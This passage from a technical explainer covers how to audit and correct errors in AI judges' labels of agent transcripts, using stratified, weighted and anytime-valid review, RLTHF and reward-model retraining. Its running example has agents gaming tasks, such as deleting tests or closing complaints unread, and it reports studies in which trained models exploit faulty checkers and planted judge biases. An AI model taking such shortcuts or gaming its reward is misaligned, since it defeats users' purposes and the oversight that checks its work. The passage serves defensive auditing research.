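where ū_i is the average payoff from the partition so far and b_i is a bonus that is larger for partitions with few checks. An error earns a payoff of 1, less a charge for the reviewer's effort. The search therefore returns to partitions where it has found errors but keeps testing the others. It also gives older results less weight as a partition shrinks, since checking its cases changes the share of errors that remain.

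Among the pictures, the search selected many white chihuahuas and brown dogs for checking but few white cats, which the classifier had learned to recognise. Across four datasets, errors were more concentrated in the groups than in random partitions of the same sizes, with entropy 32% to 37% lower. Grouping by features alone or by confidence alone concentrated the errors less.

Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that confident errors cluster together and that the available features can distinguish those clusters. They note that without suitable features, no method can do better than a blind search.

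Suppose that software divides the company's 8,500 agreed transcripts into 20 clusters, and one cluster consists of the 600 troubled cases. Reviewing ten transcripts from each cluster would use 200 of the 500 budgeted reviews and have an 89% chance of exposing the troubled cluster. The other 300 reviews could then go to that cluster and find about 60 more shared errors. If the features used for clustering are unrelated to the misreading, every cluster would have an error rate of about 2%, and the same 300 reviews would find about six.

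A later test, in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, 2020), was less encouraging. Even a well-calibrated classifier makes some confident errors, so finding a few proves little. Bennette and colleagues therefore divided the number of errors found by the number that the classifier's confidence implied. If 50 checked cases all had a confidence of 0.9, five errors would give a ratio of 1 and ten a ratio of 2. Over 1,000 runs with 50 checks each, Lakkaraju and colleagues' search scored close to 1 on pictures of cats and dogs and on pictures of footwear. It scored nearly 2 on faces, but so did random selection, because the classifier was generally overconfident on faces.

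Bennette and colleagues did better by checking images whose label changed after an unusually small alteration. On the cats and dogs, their first 20 checks found four times as many errors as the model's confidence implied. They also describe an earlier approach, in which Attenberg and colleagues had people search for confident errors and paid them for each one they found. People can look for a suspected misreading in many settings, while clustering software can group cases only by the features it receives.

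For the company, that difference could determine which errors reviewers find. Software that compares words and tools would probably group together the transcripts in which an agent deleted tests, but put one in which an agent closed a backlog of complaints without reading them in a different cluster, so a search would have to find the two separately. A reviewer who understood the deleted tests could define a broader type, requests that an agent can satisfy literally while defeating their purpose, and make it a stratum in the next batch.

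## Combining targeted and random review

The company can combine targeted and random review by giving every case a known, non-zero chance of review and making that chance higher for suspicious cases. Reviewers should then find more errors to correct than they would in a purely random sample, and the company can still estimate the overall error rate by correcting for the uneven chances. If it reviewed only suspicious cases, it would learn nothing about the rest.

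### Weighting each result

Suppose the company reviews 300 of the 1,500 split cases and 200 of the 8,500 agreed ones, drawing at random within each group. The review probability π is 0.2 for a split case and about 0.024 for an agreed one. The company counts each wrong label it finds as 1/π wrong labels, a method called inverse-probability weighting.

| | Reviewed | π | Weight (1/π) | Wrong labels found, on average | Estimated total |
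|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges split | 300 of 1,500 | 0.2 | 5 | 90 | 450 |
| Judges agree | 200 of 8,500 | 0.024 | 42.5 | 4 | 170 |
| All | 500 of 10,000 | | | 94 | 620 |

Each shared error that reviewers find stands for 42.5 cases, and the expected estimate is the true total of 620.

A single audit can still be well off. If reviewers happen to find two shared errors instead of four, the estimate for the agreed cases falls to 85, and if they find six, it rises to 255. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* gives the variance of the estimated rate as

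Σ w_h² × (1 − n_h/N_h) × S_h²/n_h

where w_h is the group's share of all cases, n_h of its N_h cases go to reviewers, and S_h² is almost exactly p_h(1 − p_h) if a share p_h of its labels is wrong. The formula shows what the company gives up when it moves reviews from one group to the other:

| Split cases reviewed | Agreed cases reviewed | Wrong labels found | Shared errors among them | Margin of error, percentage points |
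|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | 122 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 300 | 200 | 94 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 300 | 66 | 6 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 400 | 38 | 8 | 1.7 |

Reviewing a simple random sample of 500 cases finds 31 wrong labels and estimates the overall error rate with a margin of error of about 2.1 percentage points. Reviewing 300 split and 200 agreed cases instead finds three times as many errors and estimates the overall rate slightly more precisely, but it finds only half as many shared errors.

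These margins rely on a normal approximation. The same paper gives a guarantee that holds for any error rates and sample size, but it is very conservative. For 300 split and 200 agreed cases, its margin is 8.2 points.

### Setting a probability for each case

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, let π vary from case to case and use the judge's predictions to make the estimate more precise. Their estimator of the average human label is

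(1/N) Σ [ f(xᵢ) + (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) × ξᵢ/π(xᵢ) ]

The sum runs over all N cases. For case xᵢ, f(xᵢ) is the judge's prediction, yᵢ is the label a reviewer would give, and π(xᵢ) is the probability that the case is reviewed. A random draw with that probability sets ξᵢ to 1 if the case goes to a reviewer and 0 if it doesn't. The label yᵢ is needed only when ξᵢ is 1.

Suppose the judge wrongly approves a transcript, so f is 1 and y is 0, and π is 0.1. Nine times out of ten, nobody reviews the transcript and it adds 1 to the sum. When someone does review it, it adds 1 + (0 − 1)/0.1, or −9. The average is 0, the correct label. The average matches the correct label however bad the judge is, as long as π is known and above zero.

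With these labels, the formula estimates the share of transcripts that reviewers would approve. To estimate the panel's error rate instead, the company can let y be 1 when the panel's label is wrong and set f to 0 for every case. The formula then becomes the weighted count from the example, divided by N. If π is the same for every case, the original formula is the prediction-powered inference estimator.

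The variance of the estimate is

(1/N) × { Var(Y) + E[ (Y − f)² × (1/π − 1) ] }

so the choice of π matters only through the average of (Y − f)²/π. Raising π a little for one case reduces that average in proportion to (Y − f)²/π². If the reduction were larger for one case than for another, the company could gain by moving some review probability between them. At the optimum the expected reduction is therefore the same everywhere, which requires

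π(x) ∝ √E[(Y − f(x))² | x]

In other words, π should be proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on cases like x. This is Neyman allocation applied to individual cases.

For labels that are either right or wrong, the squared error is 0 or 1, and its expected value is the chance that the label is wrong. The best review probability π is proportional to the square root of that chance. A label with a 36% chance of being wrong should therefore have six times the review probability of one with a 1% chance. In the example, this rule would send 203 split cases and 297 agreed ones to reviewers, close to the allocation in the most precise row of the table above.

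The company has to estimate these chances. For yes-or-no labels, Zrnic and Candès use the model's confidence, making the review probability π proportional to 1 − confidence. A label with a confidence of 0.64 is then 36 times as likely to be reviewed as one with a confidence of 0.99. Even if the confidence is perfectly calibrated, this rule reviews confident cases less often than the optimal rule would.

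Combining targeted and random review can still save a lot of work. On data from opinion research, a census and protein studies, Zrnic and Candès report needing, at best, over 80% fewer labels than random sampling without a model. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues applied the idea to language models that labelled texts for politeness, stance and bias in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024). They needed over 25% fewer human labels in each task.

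### Confident errors with tiny probabilities

In the scenario where instruction and purpose diverge, the panel is highly confident in all 120 shared errors, so confidence is a poor way to find them. If the company sets π at 0.002 for the 7,500 agreed cases with high confidence and at 0.194 for the other 2,500 cases, it expects to review 15 confident cases and 485 others.

Each confident error that reviewers find adds 500 wrong labels to the estimate, but there is a 79% chance that they find none. If they find none, the estimate is typically about 500, because it includes only the errors in the other groups. If they find one, the estimate is about 1,000. The average over many audits is 620, so the method is unbiased, but hardly any single audit produces an estimate near that.

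The company would probably not notice the problem, because an audit that finds no confident errors gives no sign of how much they could change the result. Such an audit would typically give an estimated error rate of 5.0% with a margin of 0.9 points, which excludes the true rate of 6.2%.

Liu, Zou and colleagues saw a similar failure when they used pilot reviews to decide how many labels each stratum should get. Although both the estimate and its estimated variance were unbiased, their 95% intervals contained the true value only 85% to 93% of the time. The estimated variance was right on average because a few very large values made up for many small ones, but in a typical run it was 55% to 75% of the correct figure. When they substituted the correct variance, coverage rose to between 94% and 95%.

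If π is zero for the confident cases, no weight can make up for their absence. The estimate would settle at 500 wrong labels however many of the other cases people reviewed. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* shows that the reviewed labels establish little by themselves. If people checked all 2,500 other cases and none of the confident ones, the number of wrong labels could be anything from 500 to 8,000. For the earlier audit of 300 split and 200 agreed cases, the range is 94 to 9,594. Only the random draw justifies a much narrower interval around 620.

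### Mixing uniform and targeted sampling

Zrnic and Candès recognised the danger of tiny probabilities and mixed their rule with uniform sampling. With a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1, the review probability becomes

π_λ(x) = (1 − λ) π(x) + λ n/N

where n/N is the probability that a uniform sample would give every case. They set λ to 0.5 when they had no earlier data for choosing it. In the example, this changes the results considerably:

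| Rule | π for confident agreed cases | Weight | Chance of finding none of the 120 errors | Margin of error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only (λ = 0) | 0.2% | 500 | 79% | 4.9 |
| Half and half (λ = 0.5) | 2.6% | 38 | 4% | 1.8 |
| Uniform (λ = 1) | 5% | 20 | 0.2% | 2.1 |

Targeting by confidence alone is much worse than uniform sampling here, and an even mixture is better than both.

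In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) choose λ from data. They collect human labels for an initial batch of cases and train a model to predict the judge's squared error, ê²(x). They then pick the λ that minimises the average of ê²(x)/π_λ(x), the part of the variance that depends on π. If the estimated λ approaches the best one as the data grow, the asymptotic variance is no higher than that of either targeted or uniform sampling.

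They recommend a geometric mixture, in which π_λ is proportional to π^(1−λ) × (n/N)^λ. Since n/N is the same for every case, this amounts to raising the targeted probability π to the power 1−λ. At λ = 0.5 this is the square root, which is exactly the correction that a rule based on well-calibrated confidence needs for yes-or-no labels.

The error model may be wrong, so the full method chooses the λ that performs best in the worst case. It assumes the estimated squared errors could be off by a limited total amount and, for each λ, finds the estimation mistakes within that limit that would do the most damage. The method stays close to uniform sampling when there is little data for the error model, and relies more on targeting as the initial batch grows.

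Li, Zrnic and Candès tested the robust mixture on labels and stated confidences from GPT-4o for three tasks: finding right-leaning articles, measuring how hedging affects politeness, and finding misinformation in headlines. Sampling in proportion to 1 − confidence often produced wide intervals because the model was overconfident. The mixture was essentially never worse than either rule alone and was sometimes much better than both.

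The theoretical guarantee applies to large samples, and the method is sensitive to how much error it allows for. A small initial batch can also miss an entire type of mistake. If the company started with 100 random transcripts, they would have a 30% chance of including none of the 120 errors from the troubled scenario. The error model might then treat such transcripts as safe.

### Whether targeting is worth the trouble

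Targeted review doesn't always improve on uniform sampling. Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, ran Zrnic and Candès's code on the same election survey and changed only the mixing weight. Purely uniform sampling gave slightly narrower intervals than the default, an even mixture of uniform and targeted sampling. They found much the same on two other real datasets and a synthetic one. They also prove that a particular learning rule converges to a constant review probability, but that rule sets the probability without using information about the current case, so the proof doesn't rule out gains from choosing cases individually.

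Liu, Liu and colleagues had more success with their approximate Neyman allocation. It reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling, and helped most when there were few labels.

Researchers disagree partly because they compare their methods with different baselines. Liu, Zou and colleagues also tried the robust mixture in their audits of 19 question-answering systems. It had a lower error than the same procedure with uniform sampling for 18 of the systems, but it beat a much simpler method, proportional allocation across ten strata of the judge's score, for only four. A version of Zrnic and Candès's original method beat proportional allocation for seven.

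The simple method does well because the strata already use most of the information in the scores. On human preference data without score strata, a linear correction based on the judge's scores cut the error by 5.5% to 38.4%. With ten strata, the same correction changed the error by less than 1% in either direction. Even a correction with the best possible coefficients, calculated from the complete human labels, removed only 1.0% to 5.3% of the remaining error across all the main tests.

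Deciding at random whether to review each case separately also makes the workload unpredictable. The robust mixture controls only the expected number of reviews, and it went over budget in about 48% of runs. If the company gave each of its 10,000 transcripts a 5% chance of review, the total would typically differ from 500 by about 20. Drawing a fixed number from each group avoids this.

More precise estimates for individual systems do not always lead to a better choice between them. Allocating labels by the judge's confidence lowered the error for most of the 19 systems, but with 100 labels per system, the wrong system was ranked best 14.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% under proportional allocation. The choice depends on the estimated differences between systems, and the errors in those differences can grow even when most of the individual errors shrink.

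For the company, this evidence favours sorting transcripts into a few groups and reviewing a fixed number chosen at random from each. Giving each transcript its own probability of review is worth considering once the company has enough past reviews to test whether this helps.

### Auditing as cases arrive

A company that labels transcripts every day may prefer to keep reviewing until its estimate is precise enough. An ordinary 95% interval isn't valid for this, because its 5% chance of missing the true value applies to a single check at a time fixed in advance. If the company checks repeatedly and stops when it likes the result, the chance of at least one miss grows.

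Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, combine targeted review with an interval that remains valid whenever reviewers stop. For each new case:

1. The judges give their labels or scores.
2. A model trained on earlier reviews predicts the human label and how much human labels vary among cases with the same features and judge scores.
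3. The method sets π in proportion to the standard deviation of that variation, but never below a fixed minimum, which was 0.05 in most of the experiments.
4. A random draw decides whether a person reviews the case, and any new label goes into the next update of the model.

The method builds the interval by testing each candidate value μ for the average human label with a series of bets. For each μ, it starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the weighted results will differ from μ. If μ is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The method therefore discards every μ whose stake has reached 20 and keeps the rest as a 95% interval. This guarantee depends on the random draws and the known π, but the judges need not be accurate or independent.

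Gao and colleagues tested this in simulations with 10,000 cases and three judges. In about 8% of the cases, they imitated a shared failure by reversing how all three judges responded to a hidden factor that influenced the human labels. The intervals kept their stated coverage, and the method needed fewer human labels than its competitors. It also performed well when the correlation between the judges' errors rose from about 0.16 to 0.82. With a minimum π of 0.05, reviewers could expect to see at least 40 of the roughly 800 cases in the shared failure.

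The researchers also tried other rules for setting π, keeping the rest of the method the same. Setting π by disagreement among the judges did markedly worse than uniform sampling, and setting it by the judges' average uncertainty did about the same. The researchers' own rule needed 10.4% fewer labels than uniform sampling to reach an interval 0.06 wide. Judges can disagree on a case even when the human label is easy to predict from the other information, and they can agree when the label is hard to predict.

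The researchers measured how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with the human choice on real data from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers. Their method needed about 870 human labels for an interval 0.10 wide, while the best alternative, the robust mixture, needed about 1,100.

The method assumes that human labels are correct and that the mix of cases stays the same. If reviewers misread a transcript in the same way as the judges, the interval will be valid for what reviewers would say, but not for what users wanted.

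### Measuring errors and finding them

A sample can give a good estimate of the error rate while leaving most of the errors uncorrected. If the company reviews 300 split and 200 agreed cases, it can expect to find and correct 94 wrong labels, leaving 526. It may estimate that there are 170 shared errors, but it will have found only about four of them. Weighting each of those by 42.5 produces the estimate but doesn't identify the other mislabelled transcripts.

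Using some reviews to measure errors also means correcting fewer labels. If all 500 reviews went to split cases, the company would correct about 150 labels instead of 94, but it would not learn that the agreed cases contain errors, or roughly how many.

On average, about three of the four shared errors come from the troubled scenario. If reviewers recognise the pattern, the company can also use the weights to estimate how many such errors there are. Multiplying the number found by 42.5 gives about 120, which may justify a search for the rest.

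When a reviewer opens a transcript on a hunch during that search, its π is unknown, so the company should correct the label but leave the result out of the estimate. To measure the error rate in the new group, the company can define the group first and then draw from it at random. It should record each case's π at the time of the draw, because π may be impossible to reconstruct once the judges or the rule has changed.

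### Choosing a minimum review probability

The minimum π should depend on the smallest problem that the company is unwilling to miss. Suppose that a type of error affects M cases and that each has at least a probability π_min of review. If separate draws decide which cases go to reviewers, the chance that they see none of the M is at most (1 − π_min)^M. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the company needs

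π_min = 1 − 0.05^(1/M), or about 3/M

This is the rule of three again, now applied to a kind of error instead of the whole sample. For the 8,500 agreed transcripts, it gives:

| Errors of one type | Share of agreed cases | Minimum π | Expected reviews of agreed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3.5% | 1.0% | 84 |
| 120 | 1.4% | 2.5% | 210 |
| 60 | 0.7% | 4.9% | 414 |
| 30 | 0.35% | 9.5% | 808 |

With 500 reviews, the company can be fairly sure of seeing a type of error that affects 120 agreed transcripts and still have 290 reviews for the split cases. To be equally sure of seeing a type that affects 60, it would have to use most of the budget on agreed cases. For a type that affects only 30, even the whole budget would not be enough unless someone has a better idea of where to look.

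The same calculation gives a minimum for the mixing weight λ. In the simple mixture, every case has a review probability of at least λn/N, so guaranteeing π_min requires λ to be at least π_min × N/n. For a type that affects 120 cases, this minimum is 0.025 × 20, or about a half.

As in a random audit, needing three examples instead of one roughly doubles the required π_min, to about 6.3/M. It also roughly doubles if reviewers miss half of the wrong labels. With more transcripts, the company can use a lower π_min, because the same error rate produces more cases of the error. If it had a million agreed transcripts and 1.4% contained the error, a π_min of about 0.02% would be enough, and the expected number of reviews would still be about 210.

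For errors that could do great harm, the best π may be 1. Suppose agents deleted data in 100 of the 10,000 transcripts, and in one of these an agent deleted the customer database. Reviewing all 100 would take a fifth of the budget, but reviewers would be certain to read that transcript. Its weight in the estimate of total losses would be 1, instead of 20 in a uniform sample, so the estimate would no longer depend on whether it happened to be sampled.

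## When the reviewed labels are used for training

After an audit of 300 split and 200 agreed transcripts, about 526 of the company's labels are still wrong. If the company trains its next agent on these labels, the errors will affect how that agent behaves. Training also gives the company another way to look for errors, because the predictions of a reward model fitted to the labels will differ from some of them.

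### How RLTHF chooses pairs for review

Xu and colleagues use this disagreement to direct human review in RLTHF. Their data consist of pairs of answers, and each label says which answer is better. The method works in rounds:

1. A language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, labels every pair.
2. The researchers train a reward model on these labels. It gives each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that answer A beats answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).
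3. They calculate each pair's reward margin, which is the score of the answer that the label prefers minus the score of the other. A negative margin means that the reward model disagrees with the label.
4. They rank the pairs by margin and find two bends in the resulting curve. Labels above the upper bend (the "elbow") are mostly right, and labels below the lower bend (the "knee") are often wrong.
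5. If the margin at the elbow is m, they flip every label with a margin below −m without asking anyone. People label pairs from −m upwards until the round's budget runs out.
6. The next training set contains the human-labelled pairs, each repeated four times, and the AI-labelled pairs from the upper part of the ranking. It leaves out a band of doubtful pairs above the knee, which gets narrower in later rounds.
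7. The researchers train a new reward model on this set and return to step 3.

If m is 2, for example, a pair with a margin of −3 has its label flipped, a pair with a margin of −1 may go to a person, and a pair with a margin of 4 keeps its AI label.

Xu and colleagues ran this on a random quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to label the rest. On conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, accuracy rose from 74.7% for GPT-4o's labels to 89.6%, with human labels for 6% of the full dataset. On summaries of Reddit posts it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7%. The researchers then trained models on the finished labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their answers with those of a model that had received no preference training:

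| Labels used for training | Win rate, conversations | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, plus human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The method did at least as well as full human labelling, but a model had already changed many of the human labels. Xu and colleagues used existing datasets that contain many mistakes, so they first trained a reward model on the original human labels and flipped the labels it disagreed with, 25% of them in one dataset and 20% in the other. They treated the resulting labels as the truth in every experiment. Training on these labels gave better models than training on the originals, so the cleaning probably fixed more labels than it spoiled. But it also made the labels easier for a reward model to predict, which favours a method that relies on reward models. With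 live reviewers, matching full human labelling might take more than 6% or 7%.

Repeating the human labels to give them extra weight and excluding the band of doubtful AI labels mattered as much as the choice of pairs. In one test, five rounds of the full method raised a reward model's accuracy on the conversations from 75.0% to 87.7%. With the same amount of human labelling but without these two steps, accuracy reached only 75.8%, about the same as with no human labels.

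### Trusting the easy cases

RLTHF keeps the AI's label wherever the reward model strongly agrees with it. This agreement is weak evidence that the label is right, since the reward model learned from the same labels. Xu and colleagues therefore have people check a few pairs from the top of the ranking, less than 0.1% of the data. If people often disagreed with these labels, the researchers would rewrite the instructions to the labelling model, but they never had to in their experiments.

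Such a check can reveal that the labelling model has misunderstood the whole task, but it is far too small to find a misreading that affects one or two percent of the easy cases. For the company, 0.1% of the data would be ten transcripts. Of the 7,500 transcripts on which its judges agree with high confidence, 1.6% have wrong labels, so a random check of ten of these would find no errors 85% of the time. Even if it found one, the reviewer would still agree with 90% of the labels, and the company would probably carry on.

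### Starting from labels that people have verified

*Skywork-Reward-V2* looks for a reward model's weak spots by testing it on human-verified labels, so it can find mistakes that the model makes confidently. In each of eight rounds, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the verified ones. For each verified pair, they then retrieved k similar pairs from an unverified pool. If p is the probability that the reward model gives to the correct label, then

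k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and otherwise k = 8(1 − p), rounded up

The method retrieves eight other pairs for each pair the model gets wrong, four for a pair the model gets right with a probability of 0.6, and one for a pair it gets right with a probability of 0.9. Several language models then relabel the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

If the company verified 500 random transcripts, about six would come from the 120 shared errors in the scenario where instruction and purpose diverge. Those six could lead to as many as 48 similar transcripts, which the judges would relabel using examples of people rejecting the shortcut. As with clustering, success depends on the features used to compare cases. Among these features, Liu and colleagues include a description of what a good answer needs, but a language model writes it for the unverified cases and may leave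 out the purpose of the request, as the judges did.

In a test of one round, filtering new data with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. In a separate comparison of ways to organise the human work, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. Those who also had search engines, other tools and detailed guidelines raised it by 3.2.

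The later, automatic stage of the project has the same weakness as RLTHF. It kept a pair without relabelling it whenever the reward model gave the existing label a probability above 0.5. A second filter used a reward model trained only on human-verified labels, which offers some protection, but mainly against kinds of error that people had already seen. If the existing label and both reward models are wrong in the same way, the pair goes into the training data unchecked.

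### How a consistent error gets a high margin

A reward model learns which features predict the labels. If the labels are wrong in the same way whenever a certain feature is present, the model can learn the error as a rule. It will then give the wrong labels high margins, and reviewers who start with the low-margin cases will not see them.

The company's labels contain both extremes. The majority label is wrong in 450 of the 1,500 split cases. Suppose that these errors are scattered, so nothing in a transcript indicates whether its label is wrong. A reward model can then do no better than give the correct label a probability of 0.7 in each split case, so the 450 wrong labels get a probability of 0.3. For yes-or-no labels, the log-odds of the label can serve as the margin, which here is ln(0.3/0.7), or −0.85. The wrong labels therefore go to the bottom of the ranking, where reviewers start.

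Suppose that agents took a shortcut in exactly the 120 transcripts that the panel wrongly approved in the troubled scenario. Every label on a shortcut is then "did what the user wanted", so no label contradicts the rule that shortcuts are acceptable. If the reward model gives these labels a probability of 0.99, their margin is 4.6, and RLTHF would put them among its most reliable training examples.

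A few corrections would not change this. If a random audit found seven of the 120 and the company repeated each corrected label four times, as RLTHF does, the reward model would be trained on 28 rejections of shortcuts and 113 approvals. Reviewers would have to correct 25 of the 120 before rejections outnumbered approvals.

Real errors are rarely so clear-cut. Disputed cases may also share features that a reward model can learn, and judges that usually approve a shortcut may sometimes reject it.

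### Experiments with random and systematic errors

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of mistakes by the programs and models that supply rewards during training. They conclude that the damage depends less on how often these mistakes occur than on whether the model being trained can find and reproduce them. They found no training studies with agents on long tasks, so the evidence comes from simpler settings.

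Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models to do sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and planted errors in the program that checked the answers. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly just slowed learning. Consistently rejecting correct answers in a common format also mostly just slowed learning, because the models learned to use another format.

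Consistently accepting wrong answers did much more harm. One checker approved any answer that contained the word "Certainly", and another approved any that contained "python". Accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct checker, but it stopped at 64.3% with the "Certainly" checker and fell to 0.6% with the "python" checker. The model could add "Certainly" to its normal reasoning, but the "python" checker led it to write code-like text with an invented result.

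Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended largely on how common the rewarded behaviour was before training and whether answers that showed it were better or worse than average. When the behaviour went with wrong answers, it led to collapse if it was common and usually died out if it was rare. The checker's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. A checker that accepted answers close to the correct one on only one side made fewer mistakes at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results.

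By these criteria, the company's shortcut is dangerous, because agents already take it in 20% of the transcripts in the troubled scenario and it is wrong every time. But this conclusion extrapolates from arithmetic to a much more complicated task, where the company's reward would come from a trained model rather than a fixed rule.

Experiments that train a reward model on faulty labels have had more mixed results. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that consistently shifting graded preferences hardly affected the reward model, while replacing 25%, 50% and 75% of the labels with random ones lowered its accuracy to 80.4%, 75.7% and 72.2% respectively. The shift probably did little harm because it affected all kinds of answer alike. The company's judges, however, are wrong about one particular kind of behaviour, so their error changes which behaviour scores best.

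Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, compared two kinds of labelling error on three simulated walking and running robots. They flipped preferences between pairs of movements either at random or according to features of the movements, such as how similar the two were. With 10% of the labels wrong, errors linked to features gave worse results than random ones in 20 of 24 comparisons. However, the results varied a lot between runs, and the training method included a filter designed for random errors.

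In another of their tests, structured errors did less harm than random ones. A small vision-language model chose between images of a pole balancing on a cart and was wrong 45.8% of the time. A controller trained on its choices still learned to balance the pole fairly well, while one trained with the same rate of random errors failed completely. The model made most of its mistakes on pairs of images that looked nearly the same, where the choice hardly mattered.

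These experiments support the concern about the 120 errors. An error is dangerous if it rewards clearly bad behaviour that the model can produce more often during training, and consistency isn't harmful in itself. The 450 scattered errors may do less harm, but random errors aren't always mild. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which one Llama model's training collapsed when the rewards were reversed for 30% of the questions.

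### How selection enlarges an error

Suppose the company's new agent makes eight separate attempts at each task and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. In the troubled scenario, each attempt has a 20% chance of taking the shortcut. If the reward model scores shortcuts even slightly above honest repairs, it will pick a shortcut whenever at least one of the eight attempts takes it, which happens in 83% of tasks (1 − 0.8⁸).

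Afrin and Shihab give a general limit for this effect. A model produces K candidate answers to a prompt, and the system selects the one with the highest average score from a panel of judges. The overstatement is the selected answer's average score minus its true quality. On average,

overstatement ≤ b + √(2v log K)

where log is the natural logarithm and b is any error that raises the scores of all answers to the prompt equally. Such an error makes every answer look better but doesn't affect which one wins. The quantity v describes how much the rest of the panel's average error, written e, varies from answer to answer. Formally, it is a number for which the mean of exp(λe) is at most exp(λ²v/2) for every λ. If the errors follow a normal distribution, v can be their variance.

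The proof uses the fact that the selected answer's error cannot exceed the largest of the K errors. For any positive λ, the exponential of λ times the largest error is at most the sum of all K exponentials. Taking averages and then logarithms shows that the expected largest error is at most

(log K)/λ + λv/2

The smallest value of this expression is √(2v log K), at λ = √(2 log K / v).

In the two invented panels from the discussion of shared error, the average score has an error variance of 0.4 for panel A and 1.0 for panel B. With 32 candidates and normally distributed errors, log K is 3.47, so the limit, excluding b, is 1.67 for panel A and 2.63 for panel B. Error shared by all four of panel B's judges makes up 0.9 of its variance, so adding more judges like them could not lower the limit below 2.50.

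The limit grows slowly with K, rising by about 41% when the number of candidates goes from 32 to 1,024. But the company can't calculate the limit from its panel's scores alone, because v includes the judges' shared error, which can't be measured from those scores.

### Tests of the limit on real models

Afrin and Shihab tested the limit with reward models as judges and two small language models as sources of answers. A reward model from a separate family stood in for true quality. The table shows results for 32 candidates per prompt, with the limit calculated from the estimated variance and without b:

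| Source of answers | Judges | v | Limit | Observed overstatement | Quality lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1 | 1.80 | 3.53 | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| SmolLM2 | 4 | 1.09 | 2.75 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen | 1 | 2.07 | 3.79 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| Qwen | 4 | 1.28 | 2.98 | 0.69 | 1.45 |

"Quality lost" is the difference in quality between the best candidate and the selected one. The observed overstatement stayed well below the limit, so the formula is more useful as an upper bound than as a prediction. Using four judges instead of one reduced overstatement by a third or more, but reduced quality lost by only 10% to 16%.

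On mathematics problems with known answers, a panel of five judges also chose slightly better answers than single judges, and overrated them less. As with *CARE*, the other ways of combining the scores did no better than a plain average. The model that produced the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the comparison is based on few correct answers. Afrin and Shihab also tried to certify a limit from data instead of assuming how the errors were distributed. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate a useful one would need around 100,000.

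They also ran a small training experiment in which they chose prompts either by disagreement among the judges or at random. Choosing by disagreement gave slightly higher scores in all three runs, but the 95% interval for the difference, from −0.023 to 0.069, includes zero. Gleave and Irving had also found no clear gain from choosing by disagreement.

The limit applies to a search among answers whose errors keep the same distribution. Afrin and Shihab extend it to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the errors stay within the same bounds at each step. Training can break this condition. Selecting an answer that uses a shortcut doesn't change how likely the model is to use it again, but training on that answer makes the shortcut more likely, so an error that was rare at first can end up in nearly every answer.

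### Auditing again as the model changes

An audit done before training covers the old agent's transcripts, and its error rate may not hold for the new agent's. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects the trained model's outputs at the start and end of training. They cite a study of medical answers in which, with a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a stronger judge.

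Two audits may be too few, because a model can learn to exploit an error quickly. In one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50 of 500. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers planted eight biases in a judge, and models exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes an automatic check that can run between human audits. Every 20 steps, the judge used in training and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same new answers. The gap between their scores stays constant if one judge always scores a point higher, so a widening gap probably means the model is learning to get high scores from the training judge without improving as much by the stronger judge's grading. But if both judges reward shortcuts, their scores can rise together while the model gets worse. Gupta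 and Joshi mention a case in which training against one set of judges produced answers that also got undeservedly high scores from the stronger judge meant to check them.

A random human audit can find such an error, and is more likely to find it as the error spreads. Before training, 1.4% of the company's agreed transcripts contain the shortcut, and 100 random reviews have a 17% chance of including at least three examples. If training raises the share to 10%, the chance is over 99%. The company could therefore save some of its 500 reviews for fresh samples of the new agent's work. It could also make the highest-scoring outputs a separate stratum, since an error that training has amplified should be common there.

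Finding the error takes much less human checking than supplying correct rewards throughout training. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a correct one at regular intervals. Using the correct checker every tenth step was enough to get past most plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. Each step involved 256 answers, so over 500 steps people would have had to judge 12,800 answers to check every tenth step and 64,000 to check every second step.

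Choosing which labels to buy can reduce the cost. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models partly on the models' own answers and bought correct labels for selected problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose them by estimated reliability, but not when they chose them at random.

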